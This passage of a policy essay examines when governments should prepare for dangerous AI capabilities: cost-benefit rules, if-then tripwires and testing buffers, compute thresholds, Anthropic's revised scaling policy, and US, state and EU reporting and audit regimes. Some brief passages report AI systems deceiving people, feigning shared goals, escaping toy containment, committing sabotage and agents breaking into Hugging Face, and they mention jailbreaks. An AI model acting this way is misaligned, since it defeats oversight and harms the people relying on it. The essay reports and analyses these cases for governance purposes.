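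The deadline also depends on the measure. A rule against publicly releasing a dangerous model has to be in force before someone publishes the parameters, even if the first attack is years away. Screening DNA orders can start later and still stop an attack, as long as it starts before the attacker places an order. So for the same capability, a government may be able to wait on one measure but not on another.

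Putting an average value of H into the condition would be a mistake, because what matters is the chance of being late and how much damage happens in the meantime. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that harm takes four months and a 70 per cent chance that it takes five years. The average is about 43 months, far longer than the 14 months a legislature needs in total, yet the legislature still has a 30 per cent chance of being ten months late.

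### When preparation is worth its cost

Even a government that would be late should not prepare for everything, because some dangers are too unlikely or too small to justify the expense. A simple rule is to prepare if

C < p × f × B,

where C is the cost of the preparation, p is the probability that the government will need it, f is the chance that it fits the problem that actually arises, and B is the loss it would avoid compared with waiting. If waiting would be in time, B is close to zero and preparing early is a waste.

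In an example with invented numbers, a programme spends $200 million over five years on a testing team and a set of draft emergency rules. There is a 10 per cent chance that the country will need the programme in that period and, if so, a 30 per cent chance that it will suit the problem that arises. If it does, it avoids $20 billion of losses that would have occurred with a late response. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.30 × $20 billion, or $600 million, three times the cost.

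Any one of these changes would reverse the answer:

- the probability of need is below about 3.3 per cent
- the chance of a fit is below 10 per cent
- the loss avoided is below about $6.7 billion
- the programme costs more than $600 million

Several smaller errors can have the same effect. If the true values of p, f and B are each half their estimates, the expected benefit falls to $75 million and the programme is a bad investment. Supporters of a programme tend to be a little optimistic about every estimate, so a threefold margin is less safe than it looks.

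The cost has to include burdens on companies and the public. With the same inputs, the $200 million programme passes the test, but a licensing scheme that cost AI companies $2 billion would fail. The cost should also include the risk of being stuck with a bad rule. The Centre for Future Generations warns that the AI Act may be premature and will be difficult to amend, even though it wants governments to act quickly.

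Ng's doubt that work can be productive yet is a claim that f is very small, which may have been true in 2015. But f should rise as people learn what the dangerous systems look like, and it is higher for preparations that suit many kinds of system, such as hiring people who can test them. Yudkowsky asks those who say that nothing useful can be done yet for their schedule. If aliens were due to land in thirty years (an example he takes from Russell), people who advised doing nothing today should be able to say what to do later and when, and if they can't, they are probably procrastinating.

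It can be right to delay a programme that is worth having. Suppose the five-year programme costs $40 million a year, and starting a year later would leave the country unprotected for one year. If the chance of needing it in that year is 0.5 per cent, waiting saves $40 million and gives up an expected benefit of $30 million, so the government should wait a year and reassess. If the chance is 2 per cent, the lost benefit is $120 million, and the government should start now.

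Winter and Bullock reach a much stronger conclusion. They argue that even if there is a 95 per cent chance that money spent on a policy is wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect on the transition to very powerful AI would justify the cost "a thousand times over". By that reckoning, a $200 million programme would have to be worth $4 trillion when it works. Losses on that scale are conceivable if AI transforms the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which Winter and Bullock assume has a real chance of happening within ten years. But one testing team would account for only a very small part of the difference between a good outcome and a bad one. Their argument supports generous spending on measures that plausibly work, but it is too imprecise to show which of those measures to prefer. A government also has a limited number of skilled officials, whatever its budget.

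### How people misjudge steady growth

People who estimate these times by intuition are likely to overestimate them when something grows by a constant percentage. One of Winter and Bullock's examples is COVID-19, which they say epidemiologists dismissed in early 2020 as less prevalent than flu. Such a comparison can be accurate and still mislead. If a new disease has 1,000 cases, flu has a million, and the new disease doubles every three days, it will catch up in about 30 days.

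The International Energy Agency's error over solar power, which was growing by about 25 per cent a year, built up more slowly. A forecast that such an industry will stay the same size is only 20 per cent too low after one year, which is easy to excuse. After ten years the industry is more than nine times as large as forecast.

The same arithmetic applies to legislation. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber tasks that AI models can complete would become about 26 times as long in the 22 months between the RAISE Act's introduction and the date it takes effect. Legislators who designed a rule around the models available when they introduced the bill would be regulating quite different models by the time it took effect.

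AI progress may not continue at its current rate. People remember COVID-19 and solar power because growth lasted longer than forecasters expected, and they are less likely to remember cases where growth levelled off as forecast. An epidemic slows as the virus runs out of people to infect. Leicht gives two reasons why AI progress might stall. Investors could cut funding if the technology doesn't become profitable while each improvement needs more expensive computing power. Or the methods behind language models could prove unsuitable for important tasks, such as those that require more independence, and researchers would lose time switching to other methods.

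Since Leicht wrote in August 2024, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even bullish forecasters expected, and models have become much better at working independently. Both reasons now look weaker, although revenue is not profit and a later stall is still possible.

A plateau would delay new capabilities, but Leicht thinks it could make them harder to handle when they arrived. Chips would probably keep getting cheaper, so a new method could improve very quickly once someone found it. Businesses would also be used to building AI into their products, so they would adopt the next generation sooner. H in the condition above could therefore be shorter after a plateau than before it.

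Politicians would meanwhile have less reason to prepare. They might treat the quiet period as proof that earlier warnings were false, and distrust the people who gave them. Leicht therefore advises anyone campaigning for AI rules to say in advance that progress may stall for a while, and to ask for expertise and monitoring that would be useful whether or not it does.

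## Can a rule be written to take effect only when a capability appears?

A legislature that needs two years to pass a law can do that work before a dangerous capability exists, if it can describe the capability in advance. If-then commitments are an attempt to do this. Each states that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until it is.

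Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper offers the idea as a compromise between people who disagree about how fast AI will improve. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can expect the safeguard soon too, while those who think it is several decades away, or will never arrive, have to accept little more than regular testing.

Whether the compromise works depends on the details. The drafters have to name the capability, choose a test and a threshold, decide how often to test and how much margin to leave, and specify the safeguard. They also have to say who decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and what happens if the safeguard isn't ready.

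### A worked example: advice on building a weapon

Karnofsky calls a capability that triggers safeguards a *tripwire*. His example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches this tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes say that the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" could mean more than 10 per cent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

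Karnofsky also asks whether people with the model would do better than people without it. Judging by Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 meet neither condition of the tripwire, although participants had eight weeks rather than six months.

Nobody can safely test for this tripwire directly, so the drafters have to choose a substitute. Trials like that of Hong and colleagues come close to a direct test, but they are expensive and take months. Karnofsky suggests another experiment, in which a human expert plays the part of a future model. Some novices can message the expert while they work, and a control group cannot. The experiment shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, though it doesn't test any AI system. Researchers can then turn the conversations into quick questions for models, such as what has gone wrong in the work shown in a photograph. Most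 of the tests that developers ran in 2024 were simpler still, and consisted of questions about biology or chemistry.

Answering such questions is much easier than coaching a novice through a whole project. Failing the test can therefore show that a model is safely below the tripwire, but passing can't show that the model has reached it.

A low score is good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. High scores can also mislead if the model memorised similar questions during training.

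Since tests happen only at intervals and safeguards take time to install, the trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level. Karnofsky calls the gap a buffer. Suppose that the ability of a developer's newest models doubles every d months, that the developer tests them every T months, and that the safeguards take S months to install. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, so the developer learns T months later that its models have passed it, and has the safeguards ready S months after that. By then ability has grown by a factor of

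2^((T + S) / d),

and the trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level by at least this factor.

For example, AISI's February 2026 doubling time for cyber tasks is 4.7 months. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and that the safeguards take six months to install. The trigger should then be tasks of about two hours if the developer tests every three months, or about 80 minutes if it tests every six.

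Anthropic's early experience shows how hard this is in practice. Its first policy called for tests every three months and a buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and in one field it had not designed the tests to establish the buffer. It explained that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That may well have improved the tests, but a longer interval also requires a larger buffer, and Anthropic had already said it could not reliably predict the buffer.

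The safeguard in Karnofsky's example covers both release and storage. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the dangerous advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights (the trained parameters), because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A team of testers, perhaps from outside the company, tries to break the release safeguards and approves them only if it fails. For storage, several companies rely on RAND's security levels. Level 3 should keep out hackers who work without a state's help, and level 5 should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

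A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not release the model or even store it. It would probably have to pause development once it saw that the tripwire was close. In 2024 the companies made these decisions themselves, with some board involvement and plans for outside audits. Karnofsky thought that from about 2026 governments might be able to base regulation on commitments that had been tested in practice. He also suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a competitor without such commitments was close to building more capable models.

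### Which capabilities need a tripwire?

Karnofsky followed up in December 2024 with *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, also for the Carnegie Endowment. His candidate capabilities include advising a novice on weapons, helping a state with moderate resources build far more damaging ones, greatly strengthening cyberattacks, making persuasion much cheaper, and automating AI research. He wanted each tripwire to be tied to a plausible route to catastrophe, serious enough to justify costly safeguards, and definite enough to test for.

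Automated AI research does no damage by itself, so it is on the list for a different reason from the rest. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), policy director at METR, a non-profit that develops tests of dangerous capabilities, explains why companies care about it. He points out that once AI systems can improve themselves, it becomes very hard to say with confidence what else they cannot do. For instance, a developer could no longer rule out that its models would soon be able to help build weapons.

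Karnofsky recommends tripwires where preventing a small number of catastrophes is feasible, but thinks governments may do better to watch and react where harm builds up through many small incidents. He also admits that the dangers on today's lists may turn out to be the wrong ones. His partial answer is that many dangers call for the same safeguards. Good security for model weights, for example, would probably help against a threat nobody has thought of yet.

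### Company promises and legal triggers

Anthropic published the first framework of if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The frameworks differed in how firmly they committed a company to a particular response when a model reached a threshold. As Karnofsky described them in 2024, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and would release only models whose risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind defined thresholds but decided case by case which safeguards each one required.

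Even a voluntary promise can change how a company works. According to Painter, executives tend to see safety and security teams as separate from the main business. If missing safeguards can delay the next model under the company's policy, executives have a reason to hire more people for those teams. Karnofsky (2026), who has worked at Anthropic since January 2025, believes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Doing so required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He is judging his own employer and partly his own work, but he also doubts whether the result was worth all the effort.

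The same promise can be much harder for a small firm to keep. Painter mentions AI developers with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the security requirements might mean taking the whole team of 30 off research.

A company can also rewrite its own commitments. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, by an early advocate of such policies, says that voluntary adoption is no substitute for regulation. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. But in Karnofsky's view, no regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. These laws borrow the form of the companies' voluntary commitments and let the companies decide much of the content.

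The EU's AI Act also has a trigger that doesn't depend on the company's own judgement. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that do. The Commission can also amend the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This lets the Commission respond to better algorithms without reopening the whole Act.

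A developer can calculate how much computing power training will use before it starts, and regulators don't have to agree on what the model can do. But computing power is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A capability test measures the danger more directly, but it can be run only after the model exists, and people can dispute the result. A law can use computing power to decide who has to run tests, and the test results to decide which safeguards apply. That spares small developers the cost of testing, but the regulator then has to notice any small model that turns out to be dangerous.

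### How a cost cutoff ages

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. In December 2024, three months after Newsom's veto, DeepSeek released its V3 model. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip use at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In January 2025 DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, the reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1.

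The $5.6 million figure for V3 is the right one to compare with SB 1047's cutoff, because both cover only the market price of the computing power used in training. Many people objected that the figure was misleading because it left out earlier research and experiments, and they were right that nobody could build a company like DeepSeek for that sum. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, V3 would have been well below the cutoff.

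V3 was also below both limits on computing power. A standard way to estimate the operations in training is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses at a time and by the number of *tokens* (words or parts of words) in the training data. For V3, that is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of SB 1047's.

Lawmakers could have predicted that the cutoff would become outdated. In 2023, Amodei gave the Senate estimates of how fast chips and algorithms were improving. At those rates, and if faster chips cost no more to use, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $25 million to $35 million a year later and $6 million to $13 million after two years. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million figure would only have risen with inflation,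 even as the cost of training an equally capable model fell.

A defender of the bill could reply that the cutoff was meant to catch the most expensive new models because they are likely to be the first with any new capability. If such a model proves harmless, a cheaper one with the same abilities probably is too. This is a good argument for using a cost cutoff as an early warning. But if the expensive model proves dangerous, cheaper models with the same abilities will be just as dangerous, and the law will not cover them. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 and R1, so a later amendment could not have recalled them. A law that relies on cost therefore needs a way to lower the cutoff, or switch to a capability test, within months of the first warning.

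### When the tests stop giving an answer

In February 2025 Painter warned that developers' case for safety rested on showing that their models couldn't do dangerous things, and that this was getting harder. METR had spent months designing RE-Bench problems that would take a skilled person a full working day, and language models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Later that year a model outscored the human experts, so the test could no longer show that AI was unable to do such work.

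Biology has the same problem. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. These results aren't enough to make a strong argument that the risk is high either, and Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to resolve the question, but found those results ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that developers have released more powerful models by the time the results arrive.

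One solution is to have the rule take effect when a developer can't rule the capability out, as Anthropic did with its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If tests are unreliable, this protects the public better than waiting for proof, though some safeguards will turn out to have been unnecessary. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for making them change course. By February 2026, Karnofsky still knew of no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

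Painter proposes looking beyond test scores, so that a rule could apply when developers rely on AI for a certain amount of their research or when people report certain kinds of incident. These signs are harder to dispute than test scores, but they come later, and an incident may be the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. He also expects developers to rely less on showing that a model is incapable of harm and more on showing that monitoring and other controls would stop it from doing harm.

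### Who says that a model has crossed the line?

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. They compare this with climate negotiations, where disagreement about where a dangerous threshold lies can keep countries from acting together. With AI, one company may halt a release at a capability level that another considers safe. Customers can then switch to the second company, so the halt protects hardly anyone.

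Developers also have a strong incentive to decide that their models are still below the threshold. Anthropic's old policy would have required the company to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think that it made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, he was an advocate of company frameworks and had worked on this one for a year, so his account is credible evidence that the developer should not be the only judge.

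Painter wants outside experts to examine the evidence. He distinguishes a company that only explores what a model can do from one that gives it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second approach gives an upper limit on the model's ability, but a published report can easily obscure which one the company used. This may go unnoticed if nobody outside the company reads the report critically.

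Mengesha and colleagues think that governments should have the power to harmonise, verify and enforce developers' commitments. Anthropic's own policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A law can name an outside judge and specify what happens when the evidence is unclear, so that a disagreement leads to a decision even though the tests remain uncertain.

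### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic fundamentally changed the most prominent if-then commitment on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under an earlier version, the company had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, according to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. It no longer promises to pause if it cannot keep risks at an acceptable level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. It also dropped its series of increasingly strict safety levels for future models. Its commitment to security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights became a recommendation to the whole industry.

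Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. It also added risk reports every three to six months, which cover some models it uses only internally as well as those it releases. Outside experts have to review these reports in certain cases.

The table summarises the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as of version 3.4, which took effect in July.

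| Capability | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends that all frontier developers show |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing safeguards | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare specialists needed to design new types of weapon | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
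| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | AI systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or greatly speeding up the work of large, top research teams | Research better security, log all critical development work and test its models' behaviour | Even states and malicious employees won't become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe |

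Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one developer paused while competitors went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that some of the old requirements may be impossible for one company to meet alone. According to a RAND report it cites, level 5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had expected governments to be doing much more by this point, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

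Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says he was correcting design flaws. In his experience, a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Protection against jailbreaks was such a target, but security against states was not, and people at Anthropic had to choose between long shots that would probably waste effort and small improvements they hoped would be enough. He also thinks a pause by one company would achieve little while the evidence of danger is ambiguous, because others would see it as a false alarm.

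Critics accepted much of this reasoning but objected to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company broke promises people had relied on, and so made the next commitment from an AI developer harder to trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy.

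The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Version 2 also allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. But according to Williams and Freund, this clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the promise to pause was binding. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that people who can change a commitment whenever they like haven't committed to anything. Another complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the financial interests involved. In an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky had disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

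Williams and Freund's first reaction was negative, but they became more positive as they studied the new policy. They think openly dropping the promise was better than the alternatives, which were to pause and fall behind or to use the escape clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. They worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent in return. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

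Anthropic's record suggests when a voluntary trigger works. The company kept its promise in 2025, when the safeguards were feasible and, by its own account, reasonably cheap. It withdrew the promise before reaching thresholds that could have required a pause of several years. This is only one company, but the pattern is what Karnofsky predicted in 2024, when he wrote that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He now doubts that any frontier developer will pause for long because of such a policy. (OpenAI did pause some training in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.)

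A legal trigger would remove Anthropic's main reason for backing out, because competitors would have to stop too, at least where the law applies. But the law could still demand security that nobody can provide, and the government would then have to choose between stopping the industry and not enforcing the law. Legislators should therefore find out beforehand whether the safeguard exists and how long it takes to install, and decide whether they would accept a halt if it were missing.

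### The "retroactive" test

People can also weaken a threshold gradually by getting used to each new capability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an online essay, proposes guarding against this by considering what people would have promised a few years ago to do about AI systems like today's, and doing that now.

The essay imagines a 2020 commitment by developers to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or could act with some independence as an agent. It says AI systems have since done all of these things or come close. It concludes that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on safeguards and developers have put them in place.

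The test is a useful check on shifting standards, but in this version whoever writes the list of thresholds can too easily choose the result. Its author already knew what AI systems had gone on to do, and someone with different views could write a list for 2020 that no system has yet met. People also learn, and it would be wrong to keep a threshold only because someone might once have chosen it. For example, millions of customers now use AI agents for routine work, so "some degree" of agency looks in hindsight like a poor sign of danger.

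Real written promises are a fairer test. In March 2025 Anthropic set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly hard to be confident of this. Two weeks later, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

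The change doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6. But the company raised the threshold just as its models were approaching it, which is what the retroactive test should reveal. A government can make its thresholds easier to check by recording why it chose each one. Anyone who later wants to raise a threshold would then have to show that the original reason no longer holds.

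## Which powers and institutions can be built before they are needed?

A capability threshold is useful only if officials can tell that a model has crossed it and have the legal power to respond. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, set out a strategy called radical optionality for building both in advance. They offered it as an alternative to leaving AI to the market, and to licensing schemes that would block advanced models until developers proved them safe.

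### What makes the strategy "radical"

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such important military and civilian uses will need some government oversight.
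- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock take the first assumption as given. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version published that July, extended the period to about 15 years and argued that even a small chance was enough. For the third assumption, Winter and Bullock compare AI with nuclear technology. Hardly anyone thinks that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, even if libertarians are right that governments overregulated nuclear power stations.

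The fourth assumption doesn't depend on the first. A government that expects nothing more dramatic than better hacking tools still needs time to hire staff and write rules. Someone who doubts that transformative AI is coming can therefore accept many of the same measures, but would reject the proposed budget. Winter and Bullock consider keeping options open a moderate aim, but call their version radical because they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it.

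Winter and Bullock's claim that a 5 per cent chance of benefit justifies the spending applies only to public money. By the same reasoning, if AI could transform the economy, a rule that delays its benefits also causes a large economic loss. They therefore favour measures that they think place little burden on companies, and accept that most of the spending would prove unnecessary if AI progress stalled.

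### A light duty that the US lost

Their first priority is getting information from developers. Transparency rules require developers to publish it, so academics and campaigners can check it as well as officials. Under reporting rules, developers send it to an agency in confidence, so it can include trade secrets and security details. Both help a government write better rules later, and reporting also gives officials practice in handling sensitive material before an emergency.

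The US came close to having a reporting rule. Under an executive order from President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies building the most advanced models report the results of their safety tests and how they protected model weights from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of preparing and checking the reports, but the leading developers were already running safety tests. When the bureau asked for comments, none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often.

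The legal basis was weaker. Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, and some conservatives objected to this use. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the government later abandoned the proposed rule.

The rule did not survive, even though it cost little and the companies accepted it, because it depended on an order that the next president could cancel. An act of Congress would have been more durable but far harder to pass. The government kept some access to new models through companies' voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its main civilian body for evaluating AI. But a company can withdraw from these agreements, and may be most tempted to when it has bad news to report.

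### What the states and the EU require

States have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

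OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two measures as evidence of an emerging consensus, and urges Congress to base a national law on what the three have in common. The company calls this "reverse federalism" because states work out the rules first and the federal government then adopts them. Its proposed national law includes annual independent audits, which SB 53 does not require.

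Winter and Bullock consider state transparency laws a decent substitute for federal ones, but think reporting belongs at the federal level. Most states lack the staff and secure systems to use detailed confidential reports, and a single state could do little with the information.

The European Union has gone further. Under the code of practice for its AI Act, developers write a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it, and they must send some of these documents to the European AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with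 turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

The EU could therefore already order a model's withdrawal if a dangerous capability appeared, while California mainly has a source of information. But withdrawing an open-weight model would only stop its developer from distributing more copies.

### Checking what developers report

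Officials learn little from a published safety plan if nobody checks whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock want independent auditors to judge both the plan and the company's compliance. They concede that audits are more of a burden than reports, but think the burden would still be small if auditors protected trade secrets.

A government that may want audits later can make sure beforehand that qualified auditors exist. Two California bills from 2025 approached this differently. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Winter and Bullock support private verification in general, but point out that a government office still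 has to license and supervise the verifiers. Without supervision, developers could choose the most lenient verifier.

The White House has promoted audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company promised to:

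- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, so one company's clean audit may mean much less than another's. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, and none of the four promises includes sending the government a copy. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accepted that "it may make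 sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could make a later law easier to write, because companies and auditors will already have tried the procedures.

Employees can reveal problems that a company hides from its auditors. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks. An engineer in another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That may not be enough, because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing it to everyone without warning would probably have been legal.

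The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken the law. US railway workers already have similar protection when they report hazards. The main drawbacks are that companies would have to defend themselves against some frivolous claims, and that a badly drafted law could help employees take trade secrets. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, but it generally doesn't protect those who report dangers that involve no breach of EU law.

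Information is useful only if it reaches the right office. Winter and Bullock want secure channels between agencies and between allied governments, like the one the UK's AI Security Institute uses to share test results with CAISI. They also want the government to assure AI companies that sharing safety information with each other won't violate competition law. These measures cost companies almost nothing, and officials would find it very hard to set up secure channels during an emergency.

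### Classified tests and early access

The US federal government's main new institution is a system for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several departments 60 days to do the design work with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

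The first is a classified set of tests, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has passed the threshold, after consulting other officials. The second is a voluntary arrangement under which developers can ask the government to assess a model they are still building. If it is a covered frontier model, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government then helps choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

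The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. If the NSA found a model dangerous, it would have time to warn people and fix software, but the order gives it no power to stop the release.

Other parts of the order are useful even if no model ever passes the threshold. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute the fixes. These fixes protect hospitals, for example, from human hackers as well as from AI.

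The administration finished the arrangement in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but has not published it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that testing models before release is reasonable but objects that neither the public nor the companies can see the criteria. A government can publish a threshold and still keep its methods secret. For decades, export-control officials have told companies which strengths of encryption need a licence without revealing how they assess the danger.

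The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role, since the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It recommends having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The paper also recommends that the government publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, who gain early access to very valuable technology.

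The system has two larger gaps. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger it. It may also leave out open-weight models. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) cites an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the review exempts open-source models. Reviewing closed models could still give the NSA some warning, but the exemption would cover the models for which a check before release matters most.

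De Mooy also reports that, while officials were working on the arrangement, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The order shows that the US government can intervene abruptly without a licensing law. Companies may find a published procedure less disruptive than the improvised use of old powers.

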